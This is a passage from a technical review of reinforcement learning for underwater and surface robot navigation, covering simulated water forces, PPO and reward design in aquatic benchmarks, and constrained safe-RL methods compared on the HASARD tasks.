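and settles at u/k. With k at 0.5 per second, the vehicle stays within 20 cm of the middle. The vehicle in the caves cannot slide sideways, so it would have to point its nose partly into the current, and no steering rule helps if the water moves faster than the vehicle can. Still, a current that defeats a fixed sequence may be easy for a reactive policy. The policies that Corsi and colleagues went on to train did learn to get through caves with currents on, though not without collisions.

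The test does not by itself show how unpredictable the water is, though Corsi and colleagues present it as a way to gauge this. A perfectly steady current, the most predictable kind, could also have pushed the second vehicle into the walls. To measure unpredictability, they could have released the vehicle many times with the same commands, starting at different moments, and measured how far its paths spread apart.

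The number of collisions is also a poor measure of the currents' strength. The first impact changes a vehicle's position and heading, so every later command takes it to a different place, and the second and third collisions may result from the first. And if no water forces acted on the first vehicle, it presumably had no drag to overcome either. Corsi and colleagues do not report a replay in still water, which would have separated the effect of drag from that of the currents, or one with all water forces off, which would have checked that the simulator gives the same result each time. The second replay would have been worthwhile because Unity can use PhysX, the default physics engine in Unreal-based simulators, and *Stonefish* (2025), a paper on a marine simulator of the same name, notes that PhysX gives different results in each run.

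### Added mass, drag and slow propellers

Whether a policy trained in this water would steer a physical vehicle safely depends on how closely the simulated forces match real ones. In one dimension, a simplified equation of motion for a vehicle in a steady current is

$$(m + m_a)\frac{dv}{dt} = F - d\,(v-u)\,|v-u|$$

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed, F the thrust, u the speed of the current and d a drag coefficient.

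The term mₐ is the *added mass*. When a hull speeds up or slows down, it also accelerates the water around it, so it behaves as if it were heavier. For a sphere deep under water, the added mass is half the mass of the water it displaces. A sphere that neither sinks nor floats therefore accelerates two thirds as fast as it would without added mass. With its motor off, it coasts 50% farther before slowing to a given speed. A policy trained without added mass would tend to brake too late.

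Drag depends on the vehicle's speed relative to the water, so a current pushes a stationary boat. Under a quadratic drag model, doubling the relative speed quadruples the drag. A hull usually has more drag sideways than forwards, and sideways motion can also make it turn. Propellers that are slow to reverse add to the stopping distance. If a boat moving at 3 m per second needs 0.3 seconds to reverse its propellers, it travels almost another metre before they start to brake it.

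A particle fluid could in principle produce both drag and added mass without explicit formulas, because the hull has to push particles aside. The accuracy depends on the resolution and on the coupling between water and hull. A water surface made only of triangles has no volume for the hull to push, so the designer has to add these forces. Neither benchmark paper gives values for added mass or motor delay.

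Neither paper reports calibrating its water against measurements. Marchesini and colleagues took the drone's decision rate from the specifications of the physical boat, but they mention no measured waves. Corsi and colleagues tried various fluid settings and chose the one that best suited their "research objectives". The cave in their final test has the shape of a scanned cave in Wales, but they don't report basing its water on measurements from there.

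Uncalibrated water can still be used to compare learning algorithms, since all of them face the same disturbances. But "half strength" and "full strength" only rank conditions within the simulator and do not correspond to any known flow speed in a river or a flooded cave.

### What marine simulators do differently

Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that other underwater simulators model the physics accurately, but object that those tools exist to collect data and are awkward to connect to a learning algorithm. That objection has weakened since 2024. *Unified Planning-Learning Framework* credits MarineGym, an underwater training platform that computes water forces on a graphics processor, with much faster training and standardised benchmarks. The Stonefish simulator, one of the tools Corsi and colleagues had in mind, is now advertised as supporting machine learning.

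HoloOcean, a marine simulator built on Unreal, originally used physics made for games. *Testing and Evaluation of Underwater Vehicle Using Hardware-In-The-Loop Simulation with HoloOcean* (2025) describes that physics as medium-fidelity and says critics often fault the simulator's underwater dynamics. *Stonefish*, however, calls the same dynamics accurate. Labels like "high-fidelity" are therefore a poor guide, and looking at which forces a simulator computes is more useful.

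*A Preview of HoloOcean 2.0* (Romrell, Austin and colleagues, 2025) describes a move to the equations of Thor Fossen, a specialist in marine vehicle control. At each step, a separate program computes the vehicle's acceleration from its state and commands, and Unreal then handles collisions. Users can set the vehicle's mass, damping, fin area and the response times of its control surfaces. The default values match the REMUS 100, an existing torpedo-shaped vehicle. At the time of the preview, the equations covered only torpedo-shaped vehicles, not surface boats or vehicles that hover.

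HoloOcean modeled water more simply than it modeled vehicles. It assigned currents to individual vehicles rather than to locations, so a vehicle that moved behind a rock was not sheltered from the current. Romrell and colleagues were testing a map of currents to fix this. They also say that most marine simulators, including HoloOcean, treat the water's surface as a flat plane, so waves appear in the image but don't move a boat. The 2021 benchmark is more realistic in this respect because its waves do move the boat. The two game-engine benchmarks arguably offer more varied water than HoloOcean did, but there is less evidence that a vehicle responds to it correctly.

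Accurate dynamics also make little difference if the policy doesn't have to deal with them. *Certificated Actor-Critic* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested safe navigation in HoloOcean with a vehicle at a fixed depth and a forward speed of 0.9 m per second. The vehicle had nine distance readings, and a simple controller kept it at the requested speed and rate of turn. That controller compensated for much of the drag and inertia, so the results provide little evidence of how the learned policy would cope with them.

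### Testing three drag models on one vehicle

In *CORL-AUV*, Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much the simulated forces matter. They used three different models of drag to train policies to steer a 26 kg underwater vehicle, then ran the policies on the physical vehicle without further training.

The first model came from MuJoCo and treats the vehicle as a box with the same mass and inertia. For the second, the team measured the physical vehicle's drag by driving it up to speed, cutting the thrusters and recording how quickly it slowed, in 60 trials along straight lines and 29 with rotation. The third used *computational fluid dynamics* (CFD), which solves equations for the flow of water around the hull. One such calculation takes about 100 seconds, which is too long to repeat at every step of training, so Roche and colleagues ran about 273,000 calculations in advance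 and trained two neural networks to predict the results, one for straight-line motion and one for rotation. The networks run 700,000 times faster than the CFD software, and a policy can train with them in 15 minutes or less. Covering every combination of straight and turning motion would have taken decades of computing, so the team adds the two networks' outputs.

| Drag model | Average force error against CFD | Waypoints reached with extra weight |
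|---|---|---|
| Box | 18.5 N | 0 of 15 |
| Measurements on the vehicle | 27.2 N | 0 of 15 |
| Networks trained on CFD | 8.3 N | 15 of 15 |

The force errors are biased towards the third model because they come from a comparison with other CFD calculations, not with physical water. The trials on the vehicle are better evidence. In a fairly calm bay in the US Virgin Islands, the policy trained with the CFD networks had a 19% lower median tracking error than the one trained with the box model, and used 31% less control effort. In a tank, Roche and colleagues tried three weightings of the reward. The CFD-based policies reached the most waypoints overall, while the performance of the box-based ones depended heavily on the weights.

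The last column of the table comes from a harder test in the tank, in which the team attached 0.9 kg, about 3.5% of the vehicle's mass, to the stern. They had retrained all three policies with domain randomisation, varying the vehicle's volume and balance enough to cover the extra weight. In simulation, the policies based on measurements and on CFD earned about as much reward as before, while the box-based policy lost nearly half its reward. But on the physical vehicle, only the CFD-based policy reached any waypoints, and it completed the course in all five trials.

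The failure of the policy based on measurements shows that calibration alone is not enough. Its drag values came from trials on the same vehicle it had to steer, but those trials covered mostly slow motion, along or around one axis at a time. Roche and colleagues suspect that the CFD-based policy did better mainly because its model includes the forces that motion along one axis creates along another. Randomising the vehicle's volume and balance did not make up for the missing forces.

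These results come from one vehicle and one added weight. The course had no obstacles, so the results do not show how drag errors affect the number of collisions. The CFD calculations also assume steady flow, which leaves out the waves and shifting currents that make the two aquatic benchmarks difficult.

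## How PPO learns, and where it falls short on water

Both aquatic benchmarks test proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used learning algorithms. In both, the trained robots failed too often. The surface drone that Marchesini and colleagues trained with PPO alone reached its target in at most about 60% of episodes. Corsi and colleagues trained an underwater vehicle that could get through caves but still hit the walls. The algorithm, the hidden motion of the water and the reward could each have contributed to these failures.

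### From experience to advantages

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented PPO as a simple and reliable policy gradient method. In these methods, the policy gives each available action a probability, so during training a boat in the same situation sometimes steers left and sometimes goes straight. The algorithm then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than usual and lowers the probability of the others.

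To know what is usual, PPO trains a second network, the value network. It estimates V(o), the average return the current policy earns from observation o onwards. Each round of training begins by running the policy for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the simulator at once. For every step t, the algorithm compares what happened with what the value network predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

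If the value network predicts 0.40 before an action and 0.50 after it, and the action earns a reward of 0.10, then with γ at 0.99 the difference is 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.195, which means the action went better than expected.

This one-step estimate depends heavily on the value network, which may be wrong. Adding later steps brings in more of the rewards the boat actually received, but also more luck. PPO usually blends the two into an estimate of the *advantage*, the amount by which an action beats the policy's average:

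$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With λ at 0 only the first step counts, and with λ at 1 all the collected rewards do.

The simplest policy gradient method adjusts the network once per batch of data and then discards the batch, which is wasteful because each one takes simulator time to collect. Schulman and colleagues note that repeating the adjustment on the same data often changes the policy far too much. For example, if the robot got past a rock by luck, every pass over that data would push the policy further towards the same manoeuvre.

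### The clipped objective

PPO makes several passes over each batch but removes the incentive for large changes. It measures change by the ratio of an action's new probability to the probability it had when the boat took it:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the policy network. A ratio of 1.5 means, for example, that an action's probability has risen from 20% to 30%. PPO then adjusts the weights to maximise

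$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. The clip value ε is commonly 0.2. The table shows the calculation for a single action whose ratio has reached 1.5.

| Advantage | Clip value | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Objective (the smaller) |
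|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| +2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| −2 | 0.2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| −2 | 0.1 | −3.0 | −2.2 | −3.0 |

With an advantage of +2, the objective stops growing once the ratio passes 1.2 (or 1.1), so making the action even more probable gains nothing. With an advantage of −2, the action turned out badly but has become more probable. Clipping alone would understate the penalty for this. Taking the minimum keeps the full −3.0, so lowering the action's probability again still improves the objective.

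The clip limits how much the objective can gain from a policy change, but a probability ratio can still move past the limit. All observations share one network, so adjustments for other situations can push it there. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* describes clipping as a low-compute approximation to a *trust region*, an explicit bound on how far a policy may move in one update.

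That 2026 paper still uses PPO as its starting point. After several passes over a batch, PPO discards it, treats the updated policy as the old one, and collects new experience.

A smaller clip value makes learning steadier but slower. If every round stopped exactly at the edge of the range, raising an action's probability from 20% to 80% would take 8 rounds at a clip value of 0.2 and 15 at 0.1. Schulman and colleagues compared settings on seven simulated robot tasks, training for a million steps on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 at a clip value of 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1, 0.70 at 0.3, and −0.39 without clipping.

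### How a hidden current distorts the advantages

Those robots did not have to cope with a current they could not sense. A simple example shows how such a current affects PPO. A boat has a rock ahead and slightly to its right. It can go straight or bear left, and at this point in training its policy picks each half the time. The current is equally likely to push left or right. When it pushes left, both actions succeed. When it pushes right, going straight always ends in a crash, and bearing left succeeds one time in five. If a success counts +1 and a crash −1, bearing left is better, with an average return of 0.2 compared with 0 for going straight.

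The value network receives the same observation in every case, so its best prediction is the overall average, 0.1. Every success then has an advantage of +0.9 and every crash −1.1, whichever action the boat took. Going straight therefore gets a positive advantage half the time. The average advantage is still higher for bearing left (+0.1) than for going straight (−0.1), but single values scatter around these averages by about 1. Measuring the gap of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 200 attempts at each action.

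Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, studied this problem for disturbances such as wind. They give the value network, but not the policy, the whole sequence of disturbances, including future ones. In the example, the value network would then predict +1 when the current pushes left and −0.8 when it pushes right. Going straight would get an advantage of 0 or −0.2. Its scatter would fall from 1 to 0.1, and the scatter for bearing left would fall to about 0.6. The average advantages would stay at −0.1 for going straight and +0.1 for bearing left, so the algorithm would still learn to favor bearing left, but from fewer attempts. The trained policy runs without the value network, so the robot doesn't need to know future disturbances.

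Mao and colleagues tested the idea with an older algorithm related to PPO on a simulated walker in random wind, a running robot on floating tiles of varying buoyancy, and an arm following a randomly moving target. On 100 disturbance sequences not used in training, the informed value network raised the reward by 25% to a factor of three.

Their proof that the remedy introduces no bias requires that the robot's actions not affect the disturbance. Waves computed from a formula, like those on the 2021 benchmark's moving sheet, would meet that condition, and a simulator could replay them exactly. In the particle-filled caves, the vehicle stirs the water it moves through, so the condition holds only approximately. Neither aquatic benchmark paper reports trying such a value network.

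### When memory helps

An informed value network makes learning less noisy, but the finished policy still responds identically to a leftward and a rightward current if its observation is the same. A policy with memory can infer a lasting current from recent drift. Memory doesn't help with a push that changes at random between decisions, because past pushes don't predict the next one.

Training remains noisy even when the robot has full knowledge of the current disturbance. Mao and colleagues gave their walker a sensor for the wind's force, and the informed value network still helped because future wind was random.

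How much of the performance lost to limited sensing can be recovered by estimating the hidden state depends on the task. *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates what the robot cannot sense and updates the estimate as measurements arrive. The model recovered about 70% of the performance gap between a policy with limited sensing and one that received the full state.

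### Mutation and crossover on the 2021 benchmark

Marchesini and colleagues gave every algorithm they tested a recurrent layer, so their drone had memory. They compared PPO with Rainbow, which estimates the value of each possible action, usually picks the one with the highest value, and learns from stored experience. PPO set each motor's speed on a continuous scale, while Rainbow chose among the seven motor settings. They also tested versions of both from earlier work that add random mutation, and their own versions, PEPPO and PER, which add a crossover step.

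| Type of action | Basic algorithm | With mutation | With mutation and crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous motor speeds | PPO, 60% | GPPO, 80% | PEPPO, 95% |
| Seven motor settings | Rainbow, 70% | GRainbow, 90% | PER, 95% |

The percentages are approximate peak success rates, averaged over ten training runs per method. Within each run, all methods started from the same random seed and faced the same sequence of targets. PEPPO reached its peak after about 1,200 training epochs and PER after about 1,500. Training was capped at 2,000 epochs, and the team found that longer training brought negligible improvement.

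The crossover step works as follows. Every so often, the program makes five copies of the policy network and adds random noise to about a fifth of the weights in each. The original and the five mutants then attempt a set of hand-designed targets in parallel, and the program counts how many each one reaches. If the original does best, training simply continues. If a mutant does best, the program averages the two sets of weights:

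$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 0.6\,\theta + 0.4\,\theta_{\text{best}}$$

Since the mutant is the original policy plus noise, this moves the policy 40% of the way towards the mutant, which limits the harm done when a mutant wins by luck. The contest also doesn't use the advantages, because it compares whole policies by the number of targets they reach and so doesn't require working out which action was responsible.

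PEPPO used the same network, reward and water as PPO and succeeded in about 95% of episodes, so a good policy existed and PPO failed to find it. A lack of memory therefore cannot explain PPO's poor results. A negligible crash penalty cannot explain them either, because the penalty was as large as the reward for arriving, and a crash also ended the episode, which forfeited all further reward.

But the comparison was uneven. Marchesini and colleagues ran PPO with the settings from the original 2017 paper, whereas they tried several values for the mutation and crossover settings and kept the best. Tuning PPO might have closed some of the gap. The winning methods also had extra practice runs on hand-picked targets. The ten-point difference between PPO and Rainbow means little because the two chose from different sets of actions.

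### What a collision cost in the caves

Corsi and colleagues worked on the reward and the training schedule instead, again with ten seeds per experiment. One experiment compared a sparse reward, given only at important events, with a dense reward, given at every step.

| Event | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +10 | +500 |
| Collision | −10 | −0.01 |
| Running out of time | −1 | none |
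| Each time step | none | −0.01 |
| Progress towards the goal | none | between −0.03 and +0.03 per step |

With the sparse reward, the vehicle never learned to reach the goal. A collision scores −10 and running out of time scores −1, so until the vehicle finds the exit by chance, its best option is to run out of time, which it can do by staying still. The dense reward solved this problem. It measures progress with a series of invisible panels that follow the bends of the tunnel, because the straight-line distance to the exit can grow while the vehicle is going the right way. The two rewards also weight collisions very differently, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of more frequent feedback.

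The dense reward barely discourages collisions. It takes 50,000 collision penalties to cancel the reward for one arrival, but the policy mostly trades collisions against time. One step of contact carries the same penalty as one step of delay, so a detour that takes two extra steps to avoid one step of contact lowers the return. A vehicle that scrapes along a wall at full speed still earns 0.03 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.01 per step. Discounting makes delay even worse relative to collisions. At the common discount factor of 0.99, arriving one step later reduces the value of the 500 points by about 5, as much as 500 collisions.

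The collision penalty may have been even smaller relative to the reward for progress. Trained policies earned a return of about 1,200, including 500 points for reaching the goal. Earning the other 700 at the stated maximum rate of progress would take at least 35,000 steps, which seems far too long for an episode. The published range of ±0.03 may omit a factor of ten that appears in the paper's formula. If so, the collision penalty was only a thirtieth of the progress reward for one step at full speed.

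Corsi and colleagues added a penalty for being close to the walls, based on the distance readings. It ranges from 0 to −0.6 per step, and at its largest it is 60 times the collision penalty. In the hardest of their test caves, the added penalty increased the vehicle's average distance from the walls.

The design of this penalty may explain why it reduced collisions but did not eliminate them. The penalty adds up all the readings, so if they count equally, a narrow outcrop that only one beam detects contributes at most about 0.02. A long wall beside the vehicle adds far more to the penalty than a spike of rock in front of it. In a tight tunnel, the vehicle cannot avoid the penalty and can only shorten it by leaving sooner, which rewards speed where caution may be needed.

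### Curriculum, clip value and learning rate

Corsi and colleagues trained the vehicle on a curriculum of three caves with increasingly strong currents and compared this with training directly on the full task for the same total number of steps. The return dropped when the curriculum moved to a new cave, at 1.5 million and 2.5 million steps, but recovered quickly. Both approaches ended at a return of about 1,200, which the curriculum reached slightly sooner. The policies trained with the curriculum also collided much less often. Equal returns despite this difference in safety are to be expected, because the reward hardly counts collisions.

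It is less clear whether the sequence of caves made the policies safer, because other training settings changed too. During the curriculum, the team lowered the clip value from 0.2 to 0.1, and in the last stage they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network. Both changes were meant to preserve the basic skills the vehicle had learned in the first cave. The team does not state which values the direct training used. A separate experiment showed better results with the smaller clip value, so that change could account for some of the improvement.

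Variety is another possible cause, since a policy trained in three caves encounters more tunnel shapes than one trained in a single difficult cave. Training on all three in random order, with the clip value and learning rate held constant, would show whether the order matters.

The smaller clip value helped, whereas in the 2017 results 0.1 did slightly worse than 0.2. One plausible reason is that currents make the advantage estimates noisier, so it helps to change the policy less after each batch. Corsi and colleagues' reason is that the smaller value preserves earlier skills, which would matter only with a curriculum.

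### Separating the reward from the algorithm

*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that trained a surface vehicle in Unity with two versions of PPO, using 15 seeds. Training included water drift, sensor noise and outside disturbances. One version received no information about collisions, while the other lost 0.01 reward for each collision, the same nominal amount as in the caves.

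| Training | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no collision signal | 84.2% | 11.22% |
| PPO, penalty of 0.01 | 89.7% | 0.007% |

According to the paper's text, the penalty reduced collisions at the expense of success. But in these figures, from Marzari and colleagues' overview of the project, success rose, though by less than the variation between runs. The second collision rate is also too low to be a share of episodes, since one collision across 15 seeds with 100 test episodes each would give 0.07%. The reported rate may be a share of time steps, or a fraction that should read 0.7%. Either way, the penalty removed most of the collisions.

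PPO can therefore learn to avoid obstacles in disturbed water when the reward encourages it. The same penalty of 0.01 probably worked better here because of the other rewards, whose sizes the paper does not list, and because open water leaves more room than a tunnel. In most of the remaining failures, the vehicle neither arrived nor collided. This happened in about a tenth of episodes, and Marzari and colleagues found places where the vehicle almost stopped, some of them with no obstacle in sight.

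For the caves, this points to the reward as a main cause of the collisions. Corsi and colleagues penalized a step of contact the same as a step of delay during training, then counted a single collision as complete failure in the final test. Even a policy that perfectly optimized the training reward would do badly on that test. A lack of memory may also have contributed. The paper describes no recurrent layer or history of past observations, and the vehicle's speed and rate of turn reveal little about sideways drift. Raising the collision penalty gradually, with and without a recurrent layer, would separate the two causes, but the paper reports no such experiment.

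The reward is a less plausible explanation for the 2021 result. The drone had memory and a substantial crash penalty, yet PPO still fell far short of what its network could do.

### PPO against other algorithms in calm water

PPO's record on water looks better when compared with those of other algorithms. *Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms' Ability to Safely Navigate Challenging Waters* (Larsen, Teigen and colleagues, 2021) compared PPO with DDPG, TD3 and SAC, three algorithms that learn from stored experience. Each had to steer a simulated ship along an 8 km path without hitting land or other vessels. The team built six training environments, from an empty straight path to a curved one with 11 fixed obstacles and 17 moving ones, and trained each algorithm for 1.5 million steps in each.

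PPO completed more than 95% of the path on average in all six environments. The other algorithms managed the two environments without obstacles, but none completed more than 50% of the path when there were obstacles. They rarely collided because DDPG and SAC stopped at the first obstacle and TD3 stayed at the start.

The reward again explains much of this. By its formula, a ship that stood still on its path, away from obstacles, lost about 0.1 per step, or 1,000 over a full episode. The penalty for a crash was 10,000, and being near obstacles added a further penalty. Larsen and colleagues then removed the proximity penalty, reduced the crash penalty to 1,000 and penalized an idle ship by 1 per step, with the episode ending after a loss of 2,000. A ship that stood still until the episode ended now lost twice as much as one that crashed. In the hardest training environment, average progress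 rose from near zero to 84% for DDPG and 90% for TD3, though PPO remained the best overall.

This supports the view that PPO tolerates a poorly balanced reward better than other algorithms do, but it provides little evidence about how PPO handles hidden currents, because the simulated sea had no currents, waves or wind. Larsen and colleagues also chose a task that earlier work had shown PPO could solve, did not tune the other algorithms for it, and trained only one policy per algorithm in each environment.

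PPO's lead also did not hold for collision avoidance in every area. The team tested the policies trained with the new reward in simulations of the Trondheim fjord in Norway, with ship movements taken from historical records. In the most difficult area, a route through densely packed islands, PPO was the worst of the four at avoiding collisions. The training obstacles had an average radius of 300 m, while some of these islands were 30 to 50 m across. The ship's software merged its 180 distance readings into nine sectors, and a small island could disappear from them as it passed from one sector to the next. The policy had no memory, so it then acted as if the island had never been there. Larsen and colleagues think the old penalty for closeness had protected PPO from this problem by teaching it to keep well away from everything it could detect.

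## Learning under a safety limit as tasks get harder

In the cave and ship experiments, researchers had to guess how heavily to penalise collisions, and when they guessed badly, the vehicles scraped along walls or did not move. With constrained methods, researchers instead set a limit on unsafe behaviour, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training to keep the policy within that limit.

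### A penalty that rises and falls

The adjustable penalty is a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint. Adding it to PPO takes few changes. A second value network predicts future cost, so each action gets a cost advantage as well as a reward advantage, and PPO uses the combination

$$\hat{A} = \hat{A}^{\text{reward}} - \lambda\, \hat{A}^{\text{cost}}$$

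After each round of training, the algorithm compares the average cost per episode, C, with the budget b and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_{k-1} + K\,(C_k - b)\big)$$

Suppose the budget is 5, K is 0.2 and λ starts at 1. If the average cost is 8, λ rises by 0.2 × 3 to 1.6, and the penalty for collisions grows. If the cost later drops to 2, λ falls by 0.6. The maximum keeps λ from turning negative, because a negative λ would reward the robot for colliding.

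This rule can overshoot because the policy takes time to respond. In a simplified example, reward and penalty balance when λ is 1. Each round, the policy's cost falls by 5 for every unit λ is above 1 and rises by 5 for every unit it is below.

| Round | Cost, plain rule | λ after update | Cost, with proportional term | λ after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.6 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.15 |
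| 3 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 8 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 1.16 |
| 7 | 8 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.05 |

Under the plain rule, the cost is on budget in round 2, but λ is still 1.6, so the cost falls to 2. In round 5 the cost is on budget again, but λ is only 0.4, so the cost rises back to 8. This cycle repeats every six rounds. The average cost over a cycle equals the budget of 5, but a training run that stops in round 6 produces a policy 60% over budget.

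Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the plain rule is what engineers call integral control, since λ depends on the sum of all past excesses. They replaced it with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard tool for keeping a machine at a set temperature or speed:

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\ K_P (C_k - b) + K_I I_k + K_D \max(0,\, C_k - C_{k-1})\big)$$

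Here I is the running sum of excesses, which cannot go below zero. The proportional term responds to the current excess and disappears once the cost falls to the budget. With this term, the swings die out, as the last two columns of the table show for K_P at 0.1, K_I at 0.2 and no derivative term. The derivative term raises the penalty whenever the cost is rising, even if it is still under budget, and does nothing when the cost is falling.

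Stooke and colleagues found that the plain rule caused oscillations or slow recovery from overshooting in most tasks of Safety Gym, the forerunner of Safety-Gymnasium. Raising K removed the oscillations, but in a task with a four-legged robot it made λ jump between extremes, and the reward fell. The proportional term kept the cost steady and the reward high across a wide range of settings. *CSPO* (2026) criticizes the controller for adding more settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that includes both the plain and the PID rule as special cases.

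### Six methods in the Doom engine

HASARD shows how well these methods perform as tasks get harder. Each of its six tasks has three difficulty levels, and an episode lasts up to 60 seconds of game time. In Remedy Rush, the player collects health items, and each harmful item it picks up adds 1 to the safety cost. In Collateral Damage, the player stands still and fires rockets at moving enemies, and each bystander it kills adds 1 to the safety cost. The other four tasks are carrying weapons without overloading, leaping between platforms above lava, climbing down a cave, and shooting explosive barrels.

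Level 3 of Remedy Rush starts with 10 small health items instead of 30, and 80 harmful items instead of 40. The lights also go out at intervals. In Collateral Damage, the number of enemies falls from four to two, and they move twice as fast and stand farther away. The number of bystanders rises from four to six, and each has a third as much health.

Tomilin and colleagues compared six methods, training each on every task and level for 500 million steps with five random seeds. PPO ignores the cost, and PPOCost subtracts it from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. PPOLag uses the plain multiplier rule, and PPOPID uses the PID version. PPOSauté gives the policy its remaining budget as an extra input, and P3O increases a penalty when the cost exceeds the budget. The table shows average reward / average cost, and the budget in both tasks is 5.

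| Method | Remedy Rush, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Collateral Damage, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.78 / 52.44 | 61.94 / 62.22 | 53.16 / 68.27 | 78.61 / 41.06 | 53.58 / 61.13 | 34.86 / 84.44 |
| PPOCost | 28.21 / 6.75 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 68.71 / 24.04 | 21.86 / 8.19 | 3.93 / 1.35 |
| PPOLag | 36.37 / 5.25 | 28.75 / 5.72 | 8.02 / 9.74 | 29.09 / 5.61 | 18.87 / 5.61 | 12.22 / 5.29 |
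| PPOSauté | 20.50 / 9.18 | 3.72 / 4.80 | 1.17 / 3.50 | 26.08 / 7.09 | 6.37 / 3.21 | 2.74 / 2.76 |
| PPOPID | 38.19 / 4.90 | 32.92 / 5.15 | 13.51 / 5.14 | 43.27 / 5.03 | 27.23 / 5.12 | 14.51 / 4.97 |
| P3O | 37.90 / 4.78 | 31.91 / 4.85 | 14.29 / 4.19 | 46.52 / 5.97 | 27.41 / 5.12 | 13.57 / 4.12 |

Between levels 1 and 3 of Remedy Rush, PPOPID lost almost two thirds of its reward while its safety cost stayed near 5. Plain PPO collected slightly more reward at level 3 than at level 1, so the rewards were still available but harder to collect safely. In Collateral Damage, PPO's reward fell by more than half, which suggests that much of PPOPID's decline there came from targets being harder to hit.

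The PPOCost row shows why a hand-set penalty is fragile. At level 1 of Remedy Rush, a one-to-one penalty rate produced a reasonable policy that went slightly over budget. At level 2, the policy trained with the same rate collected almost nothing. In a separate test at level 1, doubling the rate cut the cost from 6.0 to 0.03 and the reward to zero. A designer would therefore have to search for a new rate at each level. A fixed penalty can still work well when it suits the task. At level 1 of the cave descent, PPOCost earned more reward than any other method that stayed within the budget.

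PPOPID's average cost exceeded the budget in 9 of the 18 combinations of task and level, but never by more than 5%. Tomilin and colleagues say that it consistently meets the constraints, which is close but not strictly true. PPOLag's average cost exceeded the budget in 15 combinations and was nearly twice the budget at level 3 of Remedy Rush. The paper attributes PPOLag's violations to fluctuations in the multiplier, as the PID account would predict.

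### How much of the decline is due to the method

A human player averaged a reward of 36.91 and a cost of 4.22 over ten episodes of Remedy Rush at level 3, so the drop in the trained policies' reward at that level does not mean that a better safe policy is impossible. The policies fall short of the human partly because none of them learned to seek out the night-vision goggles consistently, and without the goggles a player can't see the items when the lights go out.

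Better learning methods have since closed some of the gap. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that recalculates λ in every round from the latest batch of episodes, giving extra weight to those with high reward. The penalty can take effect before the average cost reaches the budget. At level 3, the method earned a reward of 26.21 in Remedy Rush at a cost of 4.48, and 17.60 in Collateral Damage at a cost of 3.52. The Collateral Damage reward is slightly above the human player's 16.40. Roughly half of PPOPID's decline in Remedy Rush therefore seems to come from the learning method rather than from a limit set by the task.

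These comparisons are somewhat uncertain. Yu and colleagues ran their own method five times but took the older results from HASARD's archive, which held only three runs for nearly every setting. In the CRAX experiments, Tomilin and colleagues found that three runs gave a 95% confidence interval of about ±40% of the average score. Results also depend on ordinary PPO settings. On a CRAX task that involves pushing a block, lowering the clip value from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81. HASARD used the same settings for all its methods, which is simple and consistent but may have suited some better than others.

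Final scores also don't show how often a policy exceeded its safety budget during training. Yu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot under a speed limit. PPOLag exceeded the budget in 38.7% of its training updates, compared with 6.7% for their method, although both finished within the budget and with nearly equal rewards. Such violations would matter for a robot that learned in the physical world.

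### Practice on easier levels

Each score in the HASARD table comes from a policy trained from scratch on the level where it was scored. The decline from level 1 to level 3 therefore measures how much harder the task is to learn, not how well a trained policy transfers. The scores also come from the end of training, when the policies were still learning. Tomilin and colleagues leave transfer to future work.

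Their curriculum test comes closer to answering that question, but it also includes training on the hard level. It split 300 million steps equally among the three levels. The table compares this curriculum with 300 million steps on level 3 alone, using PPOPID for both.

| Training | Remedy Rush, reward / cost | Collateral Damage, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 only | 6.65 / 3.89 | 11.46 / 5.29 |
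| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 18.82 / 4.90 | 15.32 / 5.22 |

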